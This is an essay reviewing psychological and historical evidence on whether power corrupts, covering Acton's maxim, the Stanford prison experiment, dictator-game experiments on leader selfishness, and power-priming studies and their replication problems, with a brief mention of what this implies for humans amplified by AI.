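# Does power corrupt? Evidence from psychology and history, and what it implies for people amplified by AI

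## What it means to say that power corrupts

To say that power corrupts is to say that people who gain control over others become more selfish, less attentive to them and more willing to break rules. Versions of this claim go back at least to Plato, who wanted to keep out of office anyone likely to use it for his own ends, as Sturm and Antonakis (2015) note in their research review, *Interpersonal Power*. The best-known wording is from the English historian Lord Acton, who wrote in a private letter of 5 April 1887, now in the *Acton-Creighton Correspondence*, "Power tends to corrupt and absolute power corrupts absolutely."

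Acton was a Roman Catholic and a liberal. His correspondent, Mandell Creighton, was an Anglican clergyman who had written a history of the papacy and who edited the *English Historical Review*. According to Fish (1947), *Acton, Creighton, and Lea*, the quarrel began with new volumes of this history, which covered the years 1464 to 1518, the time of the Borgias. In the preface, Creighton declined to take "an attitude of lofty superiority" towards anyone who had played a prominent part in European affairs. Acton wrote a hostile review for Creighton's own journal, and the two men argued about it by letter.

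Creighton's treatment of the Inquisition baffled Acton most. The popes of the thirteenth and fourteenth centuries had set up special courts and laws to punish heresy with death, yet Creighton, as Acton read him, had called the later medieval papacy tolerant and enlightened. The two also disagreed about whether historians should judge popes and kings as they judge other people. Creighton wanted to make some allowance for their position, while Acton wanted a presumption against them that grew with their power, on the grounds that historians must make up for the courts that never tried such men in life. The famous sentence is a step in that argument. Acton supported it with a list of rulers and their crimes, but he did not compare people who had power with similar people who did not.

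Creighton replied four days later and conceded that the morality of men in power is almost always lower than that of the mass of men. But he called them "men like myself, sorely tempted by the possession of power", and he thought wrongdoing on behalf of an institution was not quite the same as wrongdoing for oneself. The two more or less agreed that power and bad conduct go together, but they disagreed about blame. Butterfield (1931) later noted in *The Whig Interpretation of History* that the maxim does not obviously favour Acton's side. If office corrupts the person who holds it, the office explains part of the crime, and the thesis "might serve to excuse and explain as much as to condemn".

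People often quote Acton's sentence without "tends to". Liberty Fund, which publishes the letters online, introduces them with the phrase "power corrupts and absolute power absolutely", and the psychologist Ana Guinote also drops the words in *How Power Affects People* (2017), a survey of the field. The omission changes how the claim can be tested, because one honest minister would refute "power corrupts", but only evidence on many people can support or undermine "power tends to corrupt". Readers also tend to forget the next sentence, in which Acton called great men "almost always bad men, even when they exercise influence and not authority", and then added the corruption that comes with authority. He seems to be making two claims, that such men are bad to begin with and that office makes them worse.

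### Power, corruption and four kinds of bad conduct

Sturm and Antonakis define power between people as "having the discretion and the means to asymmetrically enforce one's will over others". Discretion is the range of choices open to the power holder. The means can be pay, punishment, expertise or charm. "Asymmetrically" means that the others cannot do the same to the power holder. Power differs from personal control, which is freedom from other people's influence over one's own life. A hermit with savings, for example, has plenty of personal control but no power. The two are easy to confuse because people pursue power to gain personal control. In studies Guinote reports, this was the main reason people sought power.

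Corruption is harder to define. One popular definition, the abuse of power by a public official for private gain, is too narrow, as the *Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy* entry *Corruption* shows. A boxer who takes money to lose a fight is corrupt but holds no public office. Police officers who fabricate evidence because they are sure of a suspect's guilt corrupt their office but gain nothing. *An Anatomy of Corruption* instead describes the core of corruption as using discretion held in trust for others to pursue a personal agenda. This description fits a crooked official well but an absolute monarch badly, since it is unclear who entrusted him with anything.

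None of these definitions fits Acton's examples. He accused Elizabeth I of asking a jailer to murder Mary, Queen of Scots, and William III of ordering the destruction of a clan. The *Stanford Encyclopedia* would not class such acts as corruption, since it treats genocide as a profound wrong that is not corruption. To cover Acton's examples, a definition has to include any use of power at other people's expense, whether for private gain or against accepted norms. Bendahan, Zehnder and colleagues use much the same definition for their laboratory experiments in *Leader corruption depends on power and testosterone*.

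The word "corrupts" covers at least four kinds of conduct. One is theft, as when a tax commissioner moves public money into his own account. Another is cruelty, which is what Acton had in mind. A third is breaking rules, whether or not the person profits. Senior British politicians, for example, broke their own government's COVID-19 restrictions in 2020 but stole nothing. The fourth is worse judgment. The political writer Benjamin Constant, in a passage that *Harper's* (2011) reprinted as *Constant – The Faulty Judgment of the Powerful*, argued that something in power distorts judgment, so those who govern will probably have less sound and less impartial opinions than those they govern. He reasoned that the strong can rely on their strength, while the weak need arguments.

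These four can occur separately. A ruler can be frugal and law-abiding but disastrously wrong. So a study in which powerful students keep more money for themselves is evidence about something close to theft, but it leaves open whether power would make them cruel.

### Three explanations for the same theft

Suppose an official works as a ministry clerk for ten years without taking any illicit money. She is then promoted to a post awarding contracts, and two years later she is accepting kickbacks. Her colleagues say that power corrupted her. They may be right, but they could mean three different things.

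On the change explanation, the power of her post shifted her motives, attention or judgment until she felt entitled to the money. Philosophers and political analysts have long associated power with the ability to act at will, because others offer less resistance. Guinote, who defends a view of this kind, argues that power also changes motivation and thought, making people pursue whatever goal matters most to them at the time with more energy and less regard for their other goals. Change can also be gradual. The *Stanford Encyclopedia* cites Aristotle's point that character consists largely of habits, so that repeated small corrupt acts wear it down.

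In the selection explanation, the cause comes before the promotion. The clerk may always have been willing to steal and sought the post for the contracts that came with it. Or she may have planned nothing, but the pushiness that made her careless about rules also impressed the people who promoted her.

According to the opportunity explanation, her character and ambition are ordinary, but her new job gives her access to things worth stealing, which her job as a clerk did not. Butterfield wrote similarly that no government, police or fear of disapproval held Napoleon back, and that nobody knows whether the king of Prussia, or Butterfield's own readers, would have behaved better with the same freedom.

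Bendahan and colleagues set out a small model that helps to make the difference exact. A leader chooses an amount *x* to take from a group, up to a maximum *m*. Each unit brings the leader a gain of *l* and costs the group more than that. A social norm *n* marks the amount that people accept as justified, and every unit beyond it causes the leader a psychological cost *c*. If the leader starts with *L*, the value of taking *x* is

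*U*(*x*) = *L* + *l·x* − *c* · max(*x* − *n*, 0)

The leader goes past the norm whenever *l* is greater than *c* and there is something left to take. Bendahan and colleagues assume that *c* shrinks as power grows, which is the change explanation. Without that assumption, the same equation can describe the other two explanations, opportunity and selection. In the opportunity explanation, *c* stays fixed and promotion only raises *m*. A clerk whose *c* was always below *l* kept within the norm because her old post gave her no way past it, and her new post gives her one. In the selection explanation, *c* differs from person to person, and a post with a high *m* is worth most to the people with a low *c*, who compete hardest for it. In all three cases, an observer sees someone behave honestly as a clerk and then dishonestly as a manager.

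There is direct evidence that selection occurs. In *Dishonesty and Selection into Public Service*, Hanna and Wang (2017) found that students in India who cheated on a simple laboratory task were more likely to want government jobs. Cheating on the task also predicted corrupt behaviour among serving bureaucrats, so the task measures something that matters in office. But the direction of selection depends on the country, and in Denmark honest students are more inclined towards public service than dishonest ones.

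Kyoo Hwa Kim and Ana Guinote examined whether power makes people behave worse or whether people already inclined to behave badly are more likely to gain it. In an article for the Society for Personality and Social Psychology, they describe a study of Londoners in the summer of 2020. People in higher professional positions broke COVID-19 rules more often than people in lower ones, but this was because more of them had dominant personalities, meaning they were habitually assertive and forceful. In a second study, managers lied for money more than subordinates did, and dominance again accounted for the difference. This is good evidence against the simple view that power changes people. However, the managers already held their rank when the researchers compared them. If years of rank make a person more forceful, then an analysis that adjusts for forcefulness also removes part of the effect of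 power.

The explanations can all be true at once, and they call for different remedies. If corrupt people are more likely to gain power, the remedy is to choose leaders better. If power gives people the opportunity to do wrong, audits and courts are needed to restrain them. If power changes people, terms of office should be short, since even a well-chosen person will deteriorate. These distinctions now matter for AI as well. Some people propose using AI to make humans more capable instead of building autonomous systems, and critics answer that humans amplified this way may be no safer. Much depends on whether the danger lies in who gets power, in the lack of restraint on them, or in what power does to anyone.

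### Evidence that can separate them

Ordinary observation cannot show whether power causes corruption. Sturm and Antonakis point out that in field studies of managers and officials, power and corruption will be correlated if easily corrupted people seek power, even when power has no effect. Researchers therefore need differences in power that the power holders did not choose.

Historians can compare how one person behaves under different rules. If a ruler governs one territory with a parliament and another without one, and behaves decently only in the first, a difference in character cannot explain the difference in conduct. This is about as clean a view of the effect of restraint as history offers. But the territories will also differ in other ways, such as distance, wealth and the ruler's regard for the inhabitants, and one man's record cannot show whether an average person would have done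 the same in his place. Where the rules change over time instead of between places, the ruler has also grown older and held power longer, so it is again hard to tell whether power changed him or gave him the opportunity to act as he already wanted to.

Natural experiments, in which rules or chance put similar people in different real-life conditions, provide larger samples. For example, a term limit bars some officials from standing again, while others still need voters' approval. Both the stakes and the power are real. But everyone in such a comparison sought office and won it, so the results are weak evidence about people who never would have. Officials in a final term have also usually served longer than those in a first term, so a rise in theft could reflect either lost restraint or long exposure to power, and the analyst has to separate the two. Finally, investigators can count only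 wrongdoing that leaves a trace, so they detect theft more easily than cruelty or bad judgment.

Random assignment rules out selection as an explanation. Experimenters usually use a variant of the dictator game, in which one participant, chosen at random, divides real money between themselves and others who have no say. Because the choice is random, ambition and character cannot explain why the powerful group as a whole behaves differently. But the experiment cannot show how much selection matters outside the laboratory, where power is not assigned at random. It also lasts only about an hour, so it cannot detect a slow decay of character, of the kind Aristotle described, over twenty years of deference.

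In many experiments, researchers use power priming, which means they ask participants to recall and write about a time when they had power, rather than giving them any, and then observe how they behave. Sturm and Antonakis object that these participants can guess what the study is about and may act as they think a powerful person would, while participants who wrote about an ordinary day have no such clue. They call the result a demand effect, meaning behaviour produced by what the experimenter seems to expect.

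Experiments that give participants real power avoid most of that objection but face another. Power includes discretion, so Bendahan and colleagues count a leader with more options as more powerful. But a leader with more options can also take more. In the terms of their model, adding options raises *m*, and if leaders then take more, *c* may have fallen or stayed the same. To detect a change in the person, an experimenter has to give the powerful and the powerless the same choices and see whether they still choose differently.

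## Students given real power over other people's pay

The best-known attempt to assign power at random is the Stanford prison experiment, which the psychologist Philip Zimbardo ran in August 1971. Haney, Banks and Zimbardo report in *Interpersonal Dynamics in a Simulated Prison* that they advertised for male volunteers for a study of "prison life" at $15 a day, and 75 men answered. After questionnaires and interviews, the researchers chose the 24 they judged most stable and mature, and randomly assigned half to be guards and half to be prisoners. Eleven guards and ten prisoners took part in the end. Police arrested the prisoners at home and took them to a mock prison in a university basement, where they wore smocks and ankle chains. The guards wore khaki uniforms and mirrored sunglasses and carried wooden batons.

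The researchers had planned for up to two weeks but stopped after six days. They had released half the prisoners early because of severe distress, although at least one prisoner later said he had faked a breakdown after hearing that he could not leave. The researchers judged at least a third of the guards far more aggressive than they would have predicted.

Haney and colleagues wanted to test the idea that prisons are brutal because brutal people work in them, so they assigned the roles of guard and prisoner at random to rule out selection. But the study became famous for the stronger claim that the guards became brutal without prompting. According to the original report, the guards received only "minimal guidelines" and a ban on physical punishment, so that their reactions would be genuine.

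The study's own archive contradicts this. The social scientist Thibault Le Texier examined the papers and recordings at Stanford and interviewed participants. His *Debunking the Stanford Prison Experiment* (2019) reports that the guards received precise instructions on how to treat prisoners and did not know that they were also subjects. The sociologist Augustine Brannigan recounts in Retraction Watch's *Should Zimbardo's Stanford Prison Experiment be retracted?* (2025) that Le Texier also found the prison rules nearly matched those of a dormitory simulation run months earlier by an undergraduate, David Jaffe. Zimbardo had said the guards improvised the rules. Jaffe then served as the prison's warden. *Rethinking the nature of cruelty*, by Haslam, Reicher and Van Bavel, quotes Zimbardo telling the guards beforehand that they could create "a sense of fear to some degree" and that "we" would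 take away the prisoners' individuality. In a recording quoted by Prison Legal News, Jaffe tells a reluctant guard that "every guard is going to be what we call a 'tough guard'".

Coaching does not explain everything, since the guards attended the same briefing and only some turned cruel, while others were mild and a few sided with the prisoners. One of the harshest was a drama student who put on a Texan accent and later said he had been acting for the camera. But two later prison studies, which Haslam and colleagues summarise, suggest that the coaching mattered a good deal. In 1979 Lovibond and colleagues told different groups of guards to be authoritarian, democratic or participatory, and only the authoritarian instructions produced behaviour like that at Stanford. In a study Reicher and Haslam published in 2006, guards were told only not to use violence, and they showed no inclination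 to be cruel. Haslam and Reicher have a rival theory to defend, that people become cruel when leaders persuade them it serves a good cause, but the two results still count against the idea that a guard's position is enough to make someone cruel.

The volunteers may also have been unusual. A reader's comment on the Retraction Watch article describes a 2007 test in which researchers placed two newspaper advertisements for a psychological study, only one of which added the words "of prison life". The men who answered that one scored higher on aggression, narcissism and social dominance. Random assignment spreads such traits evenly between guards and prisoners but doesn't remove them. The Stanford study therefore provides little evidence about how ordinary people use power when nobody is urging them to misuse it.

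### Supervisors who could raise or cut wages

In 1972 the psychologist David Kipnis reported an experiment much closer to ordinary working life in *Does Power Corrupt?*. MacLellan's undergraduate thesis, *Replication of Kipnis' "Does Power Corrupt?"* (2013), describes its design and results. Twenty-eight business students supervised workers at a distance in a simulated company. Half of the students could raise a worker's pay, cut it or transfer the worker, while the other half could only use persuasion.

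The supervisors with these powers made 198 attempts to influence workers, and only 32 of those (16 per cent) relied on persuasion. They also rated their workers lower than the other supervisors did, and those who had tried to influence workers more often gave lower ratings. Supervisors without powers were almost three times as likely to think the workers had made an effort of their own accord. When Kipnis asked whether they would like to meet a worker for a coffee or a Coke, 79 per cent of the supervisors without powers said yes, against 35 per cent of those with them. With 14 people in each group, that is a difference of about six people. Kipnis had thought that power might corrupt by inflating self-esteem, but he found no difference between the groups.

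Only the supervisors who controlled pay used it, which is unsurprising because the others could not. The low opinion these supervisors had of the workers is more interesting as possible evidence that power changes people, because both groups answered the same questions. But they could have formed that opinion without becoming worse people. A supervisor who offers a raise and then sees output go up cannot tell whether the worker cared about the job or the money, while one who could only ask can rule out the money.

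MacLellan searched for a published replication of Kipnis's experiment and asked about nine specialists, none of whom knew of one. In his own pilot study, seven participants emailed invented workers who were supposedly solving Sudoku puzzles. He reported that the participants hardly ever used their powers, and suggested that management norms had softened over forty years. But he seems to have counted only threats of punishment. Every participant who controlled pay offered a two-dollar raise for better work, and raises were among the powers in Kipnis's experiment. Seven people would also have been too few to confirm or overturn Kipnis's results, so the evidence for them still comes from his original 28 participants.

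### The dictator game with followers

Bendahan and colleagues used many more participants and real money. In their first study, 478 students at a Swiss business school took part during class. The researchers randomly appointed 162 of them as leaders and made the rest followers. In a version of the dictator game, each leader made a single, anonymous decision about pay, with the followers sitting in the same room. Leaders had either one follower or three, and either three payment options or those three plus a much more selfish one. The payments in points were as follows, with 100 points worth $5.60.

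| Leader's choice | Leader receives | A single follower receives | Each of three followers receives |
|---|---|---|---|
| Default | 220 | 190 | 190 |
| Even split | 210 | 210 | 210 |
| Selfish | 270 | 130 | 170 |
| Very selfish (only for leaders with four options) | 370 | 10 | 130 |

The leaders saw only one of these names, "default". A leader who chose the even split lost 10 points, but the group's total rose. Both selfish options lowered the total, because the followers together lost 6 points for every 5 the leader gained.

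The predicted probability that a leader would choose selfishly was 0.39 with one follower and three options. It rose to 0.61 with three followers, 0.59 with a fourth option, and 0.78 with both. Each leader knew of only one version of the game, so a demand effect is unlikely. To check that others would see these differences as differences in power, Bendahan and colleagues described one of three versions of the game to each of 90 similar students. On average, the students rated the leader's power at 4.7 out of 7 with one follower and three options, and at 5.8 with three followers and four options.

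The second study followed 168 leaders through fifteen decisions, split into three stages of five. Before anyone knew who would lead, the participants said what a responsible leader should choose. About 81 per cent chose the default, 16 per cent the even split and only 3 per cent the selfish option, and the researchers announced these results to everyone. In the first stage, every leader had one follower. The default gave the leader 100 points and the follower 70, while the selfish option gave them 150 and 10. The setup then stayed the same for 96 leaders. The other 72 received two more followers in the second stage, and in the third a very selfish option that paid the leader 250 points and each follower 10. Leaders earned $59 on average and up to $98, which are high stakes for a student experiment.

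Most leaders had said that a responsible leader would not choose selfishly. Of these, only 13 of the 67 whose power later grew (19 per cent) avoided selfish choices throughout the second and third stages, compared with 44 of the 94 whose power stayed the same (47 per cent). Extra power therefore made people more likely to break a standard they had endorsed shortly before, although more than half of those whose power stayed the same broke it too.

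The increase came mostly in the third stage. For leaders whose power grew, the predicted probability of choosing selfishly in all five rounds was 0.20 in the first stage, 0.25 once they had more followers and 0.39 once they had the extra option. The first increase was just short of statistical significance (*p* = 0.06), but the second was clear. For the other leaders, the probability stayed between 0.13 and 0.15, so repeating the decision did not by itself make people more selfish.

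Bendahan and colleagues had also given the participants a personality test some weeks earlier. Leaders who scored high on honesty made fewer selfish choices at the start. The researchers had expected honesty to protect these leaders from corruption as their power grew, but found no sign that it did. On this evidence, an organisation that picks honest leaders can expect them to behave better at first, but can't rely on their honesty to keep them from abusing greater power.

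Testosterone, which the researchers measured in saliva, did make a difference. Power increased selfish choices among leaders with low testosterone, but the effect was more than twice as large among those with high testosterone. The researchers did not administer the hormone, so a related trait could be responsible. A later study gives only modest support, partly because it measured what people said they would do with power rather than whether they took money from subordinates. In *Power Increases the Socially Toxic Component of Narcissism*, Mead, Baumeister and colleagues told some of their 206 participants that they would be the boss of a group task and decide how to share out the rewards. They told the others that everyone would have equal control. The participants then filled in questionnaires while waiting for a task that never took place. Among those with high testosterone, the prospect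 of being the boss increased their stated willingness to misuse power, and the difference from those with low testosterone was significant (*p* = 0.039). The corresponding difference was not significant for feelings of entitlement (*p* = 0.091), which Mead and colleagues had proposed as the cause.

### Weaker scruples or a better offer

Random assignment shows that the extra followers and options caused the extra selfishness, but not that the leaders' characters changed. In the first study, a leader with one follower gained 50 points by taking 60 from that student, nearly a third of the student's pay. A leader with three followers gained the same 50 points by taking 20 from each, about a tenth of their pay. The total loss was the same, but many people would rather take a little from three people than a lot from one. Such a person could refuse the points with one follower and take them with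 three without any change in character.

Bendahan and colleagues acknowledge this and reply that real corruption often works the same way, since a leader who steals public funds takes little from each taxpayer. This is a fair defence of the experiment's realism. It also suggests that theft gets easier as the number of victims grows, which is troubling, but is a result about the situation more than about the leader.

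The effect of the fourth option is better evidence of change, at least if the paper's model of the corrupt leader is right. In that model, each unit taken beyond the norm brings a gain *l* and a psychological cost *c*. The very selfish option triples the amount taken, so it triples both. A leader who refused 50 points because *c* was greater than *l* should also refuse 150. If more leaders choose selfishly when the larger prize is available, *c* must have fallen for some of them.

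However, this only follows if the psychological cost rises in step with the amount taken. Suppose instead that breaking the norm has a fixed cost *k*, however much the leader takes. The value of taking *x* would then be

*U*(*x*) = *L* + *l·x* − *k*, whenever *x* is greater than *n*

A leader for whom *k* is worth 100 points would refuse 50 points and accept 150, with no change in scruples. It seems plausible that some people are like this. An employee who would never pad a lunch bill may still be tempted by a large bribe, because a small gain is not worth feeling like a thief.

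The same problem affects the comparison between the least and the most powerful leaders. The least powerful could gain 50 points by making one student lose 60. The most powerful could gain 150 points by making three students lose 60 each, so they could gain three times as much while doing the same harm to each victim. The rise from 0.39 to 0.78 could therefore reflect weaker scruples, the larger gain, or both. Bendahan and colleagues suggest a cleaner test, in which the leader gains more followers and other options while the options for paying the first follower stay the same. If the leader then treated the first follower worse, a larger gain from that follower could not explain it.

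### A second attempt with different results

Giurge, van Dijke and colleagues published results from the first version of the game, run at a European university, in *Does power corrupt the mind?* (2019). They assigned 177 students to be leaders and analysed 149 of them, excluding the rest mainly because of small sessions or unreliable questionnaire answers. The table compares the share of leaders who chose selfishly with the predicted probabilities from the Swiss study.

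| Followers and options | Bendahan and colleagues | Giurge and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| One follower, three options | 39% | 24% (10 of 42) |
| Three followers, three options | 61% | 26% (9 of 34) |
| One follower, four options | 59% | 53% (23 of 43) |
| Three followers, four options | 78% | 47% (14 of 30) |

In the newer study, a fourth option roughly doubled the share of selfish choices, from 25 to 51 per cent, but extra followers made no difference. The second Swiss study had found only a small effect of extra followers. So the evidence that a larger following makes leaders more selfish is weak, while the effect of extra options appeared in all three studies. But when Giurge and colleagues included 14 leaders they had excluded because their sessions were too small to guarantee anonymity, the effect of extra options was no longer statistically significant. They suggest that leaders may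 act less selfishly when they can work out who their followers are.

Of the 73 leaders with four options, 16 took the larger selfish prize and 21 took the smaller one. The smaller prize was about as popular as it had been among leaders who had no larger one to choose. The larger prize may have tempted people who would otherwise have behaved well, or it may have attracted those who would have been selfish anyway, while others took the smaller prize because it now seemed moderate. Giurge and colleagues doubt the second explanation, but each leader chose only once, so the totals cannot rule it out. They propose giving each leader only one selfish option, modest for some and extreme for others, so that leaders could not compare the two.

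They also gave the leaders a standard test of moral reasoning, after the leaders had learned their role but before they chose the payments. The test presented three dilemmas, such as whether a doctor should give an overdose of painkillers to a patient in pain, and asked which considerations mattered most. A high score meant giving more weight to general principles of justice and welfare than to self-interest or convention. Leaders with three followers scored about 6.6 points lower than leaders with one, who averaged 39. The fourth option had no clear effect on the scores.

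This is the best evidence of change from any of these games. Everyone considered the same dilemmas and nobody was paid for particular answers, so a larger prize cannot explain the difference. But assignment to groups was not entirely random, because a leader could have three followers only if enough students turned up. Where the researchers recorded session size, leaders with three followers tended to be in larger sessions, which may have affected their answers. Giurge and colleagues found what they call suggestive evidence that less principled reasoning led to more selfish choices. Yet the leaders with three followers, whose reasoning about the doctor and his patient was less principled, were no more likely than the others to take their own followers' money.

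## Power and risk-taking, and the dispute over how power is studied

In the pay experiments, leaders with more power usually also had more to gain from behaving badly, so they could behave worse without having become worse people. Researchers can avoid this problem by giving people power in one task and then observing them in another, where that power is of no use. Psychologists have often tried this with risk-taking. If someone who has just taken charge of a group bets more boldly in an unrelated game, the change must be in the person. Taking risks is not corrupt in itself, but stealing and breaking rules usually carry some risk of getting caught, so anything that makes people bolder could also make them more willing to do wrong.

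### How power might make people bolder

Much of this research takes its predictions from approach-inhibition theory, which the psychologists Dacher Keltner, Deborah Gruenfeld and Cameron Anderson published in 2003. They drew on the idea that people have one mental system for pursuing rewards (approach) and another that makes them watchful and cautious when they face threats (inhibition). In their theory, power shifts the balance towards approach.

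Powerful people have easier access to money, comfort and praise, and others rarely get in their way, so they come to notice opportunities. They then feel happier and judge things quickly, and finally they act on what they want. Powerless people depend on others for money, comfort and praise and have more reason to fear punishment, so they watch for trouble. This leaves them more anxious and careful in their thinking, and they end up holding back.

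Suppose an engineer becomes head of her department. As a junior she hesitated to speak in meetings, because annoying her boss could have lost her a promotion. Now nobody in the room can do her much harm, so she speaks as soon as she has something to say. The theory predicts that she will be more likely to point out a design fault that everyone else was too nervous to mention, and also more likely to make a crude joke about a colleague.

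So far this is close to the opportunity explanation, since she is bolder because she faces fewer penalties. But Keltner and his co-authors also claimed that power alters attention and mood, which makes their theory a version of the change explanation. If they are right, she should still be somewhat bolder outside the meeting, for example at a casino, where her job gives her no protection.

Anderson and Adam Galinsky tested the link between power and risk-taking in five studies, reported in *Power, Optimism, and Risk-Taking* (2006). In the first two, people who generally felt powerful, and people whom the researchers had led to feel powerful, were more optimistic about risks. In the third, a reminder of power that participants did not consciously notice affected how much risk they preferred. In the fourth, participants who felt powerful were more willing to have unprotected sex. In the fifth,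 negotiators with a stronger sense of power revealed more about what they wanted, which is risky because the other side can exploit it. Optimism about the risks, rather than confidence in one's own abilities, accounted for the effect.

A Newswise press release applied these findings to heads of state and chief executives, although the participants were students. Another weakness is that all five studies measured risk-taking through self-reports or hypothetical situations, according to *The problem of demand effects in power studies* (Khademi, Schmid Mast and colleagues, 2021). The fifth study also relied on the sense of power its negotiators already had, so bold people may simply have felt more powerful to begin with.

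### Why power priming invites guessing

Galinsky, Gruenfeld and Magee introduced the usual writing task for power priming in *From power to action* (2003). Some participants write about a time when they had power, others about a time when someone had power over them, and a neutral group about an ordinary event such as the previous day. Researchers who use the task assume that almost everyone has held power at some point and that remembering it brings back the accompanying state of mind. Other versions ask people to imagine being a boss or to act the part. All these methods are cheap and need no real hierarchy. Khademi and colleagues cite a review of 399 experiments up to 2015 in which more than half of the manipulations were of this kind.

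The researcher cannot control which memory participants choose, so one may recall babysitting and another sacking an employee. The instructions also mention power explicitly, which risks the demand effects that Sturm and Antonakis warned about.

Many researchers make matters worse by asking participants how powerful they feel straight after the essay, to check that the priming worked (a "manipulation check"). A participant who writes about power, rates her own power and is then asked about taking risks can easily guess the hypothesis, and may tick 6 instead of 5 to be helpful.

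Experimenters' expectations can also affect the results of power studies. In *Experimenters' Expectations May Shape Priming Results*, the Association for Psychological Science describes experiments that Thandiwe Gilder and Erin Heerey published in 2018. Participants unscrambled sentences designed to make them feel either powerful or powerless. The experimenters thought they knew which sentences each person had received, but half the time the computer had secretly switched them. On four tasks, including one about risk, participants' behaviour depended more on what the experimenter believed than on which sentences they had unscrambled. Participants also rated experimenters as friendlier and more trustworthy when the experimenters believed the participants were in the high-power group, so the experimenters had probably treated them differently without noticing. Gilder and Heerey advised scepticism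 about priming results where the experimenter knew who was in which group, but they did not conclude that all earlier results were wrong.

### A test with lottery tickets and balloons

Khademi and colleagues compared the effects of priming people to think about power with the effects of giving them a small amount of real power. One of the researchers, Christian Zehnder, had also worked on the Swiss pay experiments. They recruited participants online and analysed results from 1,632 people. About half did the writing task, recalling either a time when they had power or a time when someone had power over them.

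The rest did no writing and took part in groups of seven. One person, the allocator, divided five lottery tickets among five others, while the seventh, the observer, saw the division but had no say in it. Each ticket gave a one-in-ten chance of winning an extra dollar. Allocators could not keep any tickets and earned the same $3 as observers, so they started the next part of the study no richer than observers. The instructions did not mention power. The researchers compared allocators with observers, and people who had written about having power with people who had written about lacking it. Within each method, they asked about half the participants how powerful they felt.

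Everyone then did the same three tasks. First, participants inflated ten balloons on a screen. They earned a point for each puff but lost all of a balloon's points if it burst, and 100 points were worth a dollar. Next, they rated their willingness to take risks from 1 to 7. Finally, they made twenty choices between a 50 per cent chance of $7 and a safe sum that rose from nothing to $4.75. One participant in seven received the outcome of one of these choices. Allocators' power over lottery tickets did not make their balloons less likely to burst, so if they had taken more risks, better odds could not have been the reason.

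At the end, participants had to pick the relationship under study from a list of 18, for a ten-cent bonus, and state its direction. The table shows how many got it right and how much higher the powerful participants rated their willingness to take risks.

| Source of power | Asked how powerful they felt? | Identified the hypothesis | Difference in self-rated risk-taking (7-point scale) |
|---|---|---|---|
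| Lottery tickets | No | 7% | 0.05 |
| Lottery tickets | Yes | 32% | 0.20 |
| Writing task | No | 33% | 0.25 |
| Writing task | Yes | 46% | 0.18 |

Some of these people may have worked out the answer only when they saw the list. Khademi and colleagues had first asked an open question about the study's aim, and far fewer people got it right, from 0.5 per cent in the first group to 12 per cent in the last. The true figures probably lie in between. On either measure, priming makes the hypothesis much easier to guess.

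Across all four groups, power raised people's ratings of their own willingness to take risks by 0.17 points, about a tenth of a standard deviation (*p* = 0.04). It had no detectable effect on how far they inflated the balloons (*p* = 0.65) or on their choices between the gamble and the safe sum (*p* = 0.87). Even the effect on self-ratings is uncertain, because a *p*-value of 0.04 is weak evidence when researchers test three outcomes.

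Khademi and colleagues had also expected power to have a larger effect where more people could guess the hypothesis, but the results do not show this. The differences in the last column are too small to tell apart, and the group with the most correct guesses did not have the largest difference. Some participants may have guessed the hypothesis and ignored it or acted against it. So the experiment shows that priming creates the conditions for demand effects, but not that demand effects explain the earlier findings on risk.

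The results with money at stake are more damaging to the theory. The researchers calculated that with 400 people in each group, they had an 88 per cent chance of detecting an effect of a fifth of a standard deviation. They also point to four earlier papers in which power had no overall effect on risk-taking when the choices had real consequences. Allocators reported feeling powerful even though each ticket was worth only ten cents on average. In a separate test with 606 people, allocators rated their feeling of power at 5.2 out of 7, slightly higher than people who had written about having power. If feeling powerful makes people take more risks, the allocators should have done so.

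### Golf and other failed replications

Other results from power priming have also failed to replicate. In 2012, Pascal Burgmer and Birte Englich reported that people who had written about having power did better at golf putting and darts by about 0.7 standard deviations, a large effect for a few minutes of writing. In *Direct and Conceptual Replications of Burgmer & Englich (2012)*, published in 2015, Cusack, Vezenkova and colleagues repeated the golf experiment twice. In the first, 73 students took eight putts each, and those who had written about power holed 4.25 on average, compared with 4.05 for the others. In the second, with 70 students and twice the distance, the averages were 2.31 and 1.71. Neither difference was statistically significant. When further online experiments were included, the effect on motor skill was 0.09 standard deviations among 603 people (95 per cent confidence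 interval −0.07 to 0.22).

The golf study is relevant to corruption because the students did the same writing task that researchers use to study selfishness and risk. In the first attempt, they followed the instructions well. Judges who did not know the study's purpose rated the narrators' power at 5.4 on an eight-point scale in the power essays and 1.3 in the control essays. But when the students rated how much in charge they had felt in the situation they described, the two groups barely differed. Writing about power therefore does not guarantee that the writer feels powerful. Well-known priming results on taking other people's perspective and on moral hypocrisy have also failed to replicate.

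### Pooling hundreds of studies

Despite these failures, Sabey, Shanklin and colleagues (2025) concluded in *The approach-inhibition theory of power* that the theory is "well-supported". Their meta-analysis, which statistically combined the results of many studies, covered 1,712 effects from 813 separate samples, with 269,534 participants in all. As the theory predicts, power was associated with more attention to rewards, better moods, quicker thinking and less inhibited behaviour. The associations were stronger for approach than for inhibition, so power seems to encourage people more than powerlessness holds them back. Sabey and colleagues also found that power affected behaviour mainly through feelings, whereas psychologists had tended to emphasise its effects on thinking.

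A smaller meta-analysis shows that the definition of power matters a good deal. In *The behavioral theory of approach-inhibition of power*, Wei and Jiao (2025) pooled 261 effects from studies in China, the United States and elsewhere. They separated power people actually held, such as a senior position in a company, from the feeling of being powerful. The table gives the average correlations with behaviour, where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one.

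| Kind of power | Approach behaviour | Inhibited behaviour |
|---|---|---|
| Actual position | 0.09 (39 effects) | 0.09 (5 effects) |
| Feeling powerful | 0.23 (154 effects) | −0.16 (63 effects) |

A person's actual position accounts for less than 1 per cent of the variation in approach behaviour. Its correlation with inhibited behaviour is the opposite of what the theory predicts, though five effects are too few to support a firm conclusion. Feeling powerful predicts behaviour better, but someone with no authority can feel powerful, and the maxim that power corrupts is about people who have authority.

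Wei and Jiao also separated useful approach behaviour, such as proposing new ideas, from harmful behaviour, such as aggression, cheating and corruption. Power correlated about equally with both (0.21 and 0.19). If these figures are right, people with power or a sense of it tend to do more of both than other people.

The third meta-analysis, *The effects of state power on prosocial behavior* (Zhu, He and Sun, 2024), is about helping. It covers 106 comparisons between people whom experimenters had made to feel powerful and people whom they had made to feel powerless. The two groups did not clearly differ in how helpful they were. The average difference was −0.08 standard deviations both when researchers observed what people did and when they relied on what people said, and neither figure was distinguishable from zero. Results were similar whether the experimenters had given participants a powerful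 role or asked them to remember one.

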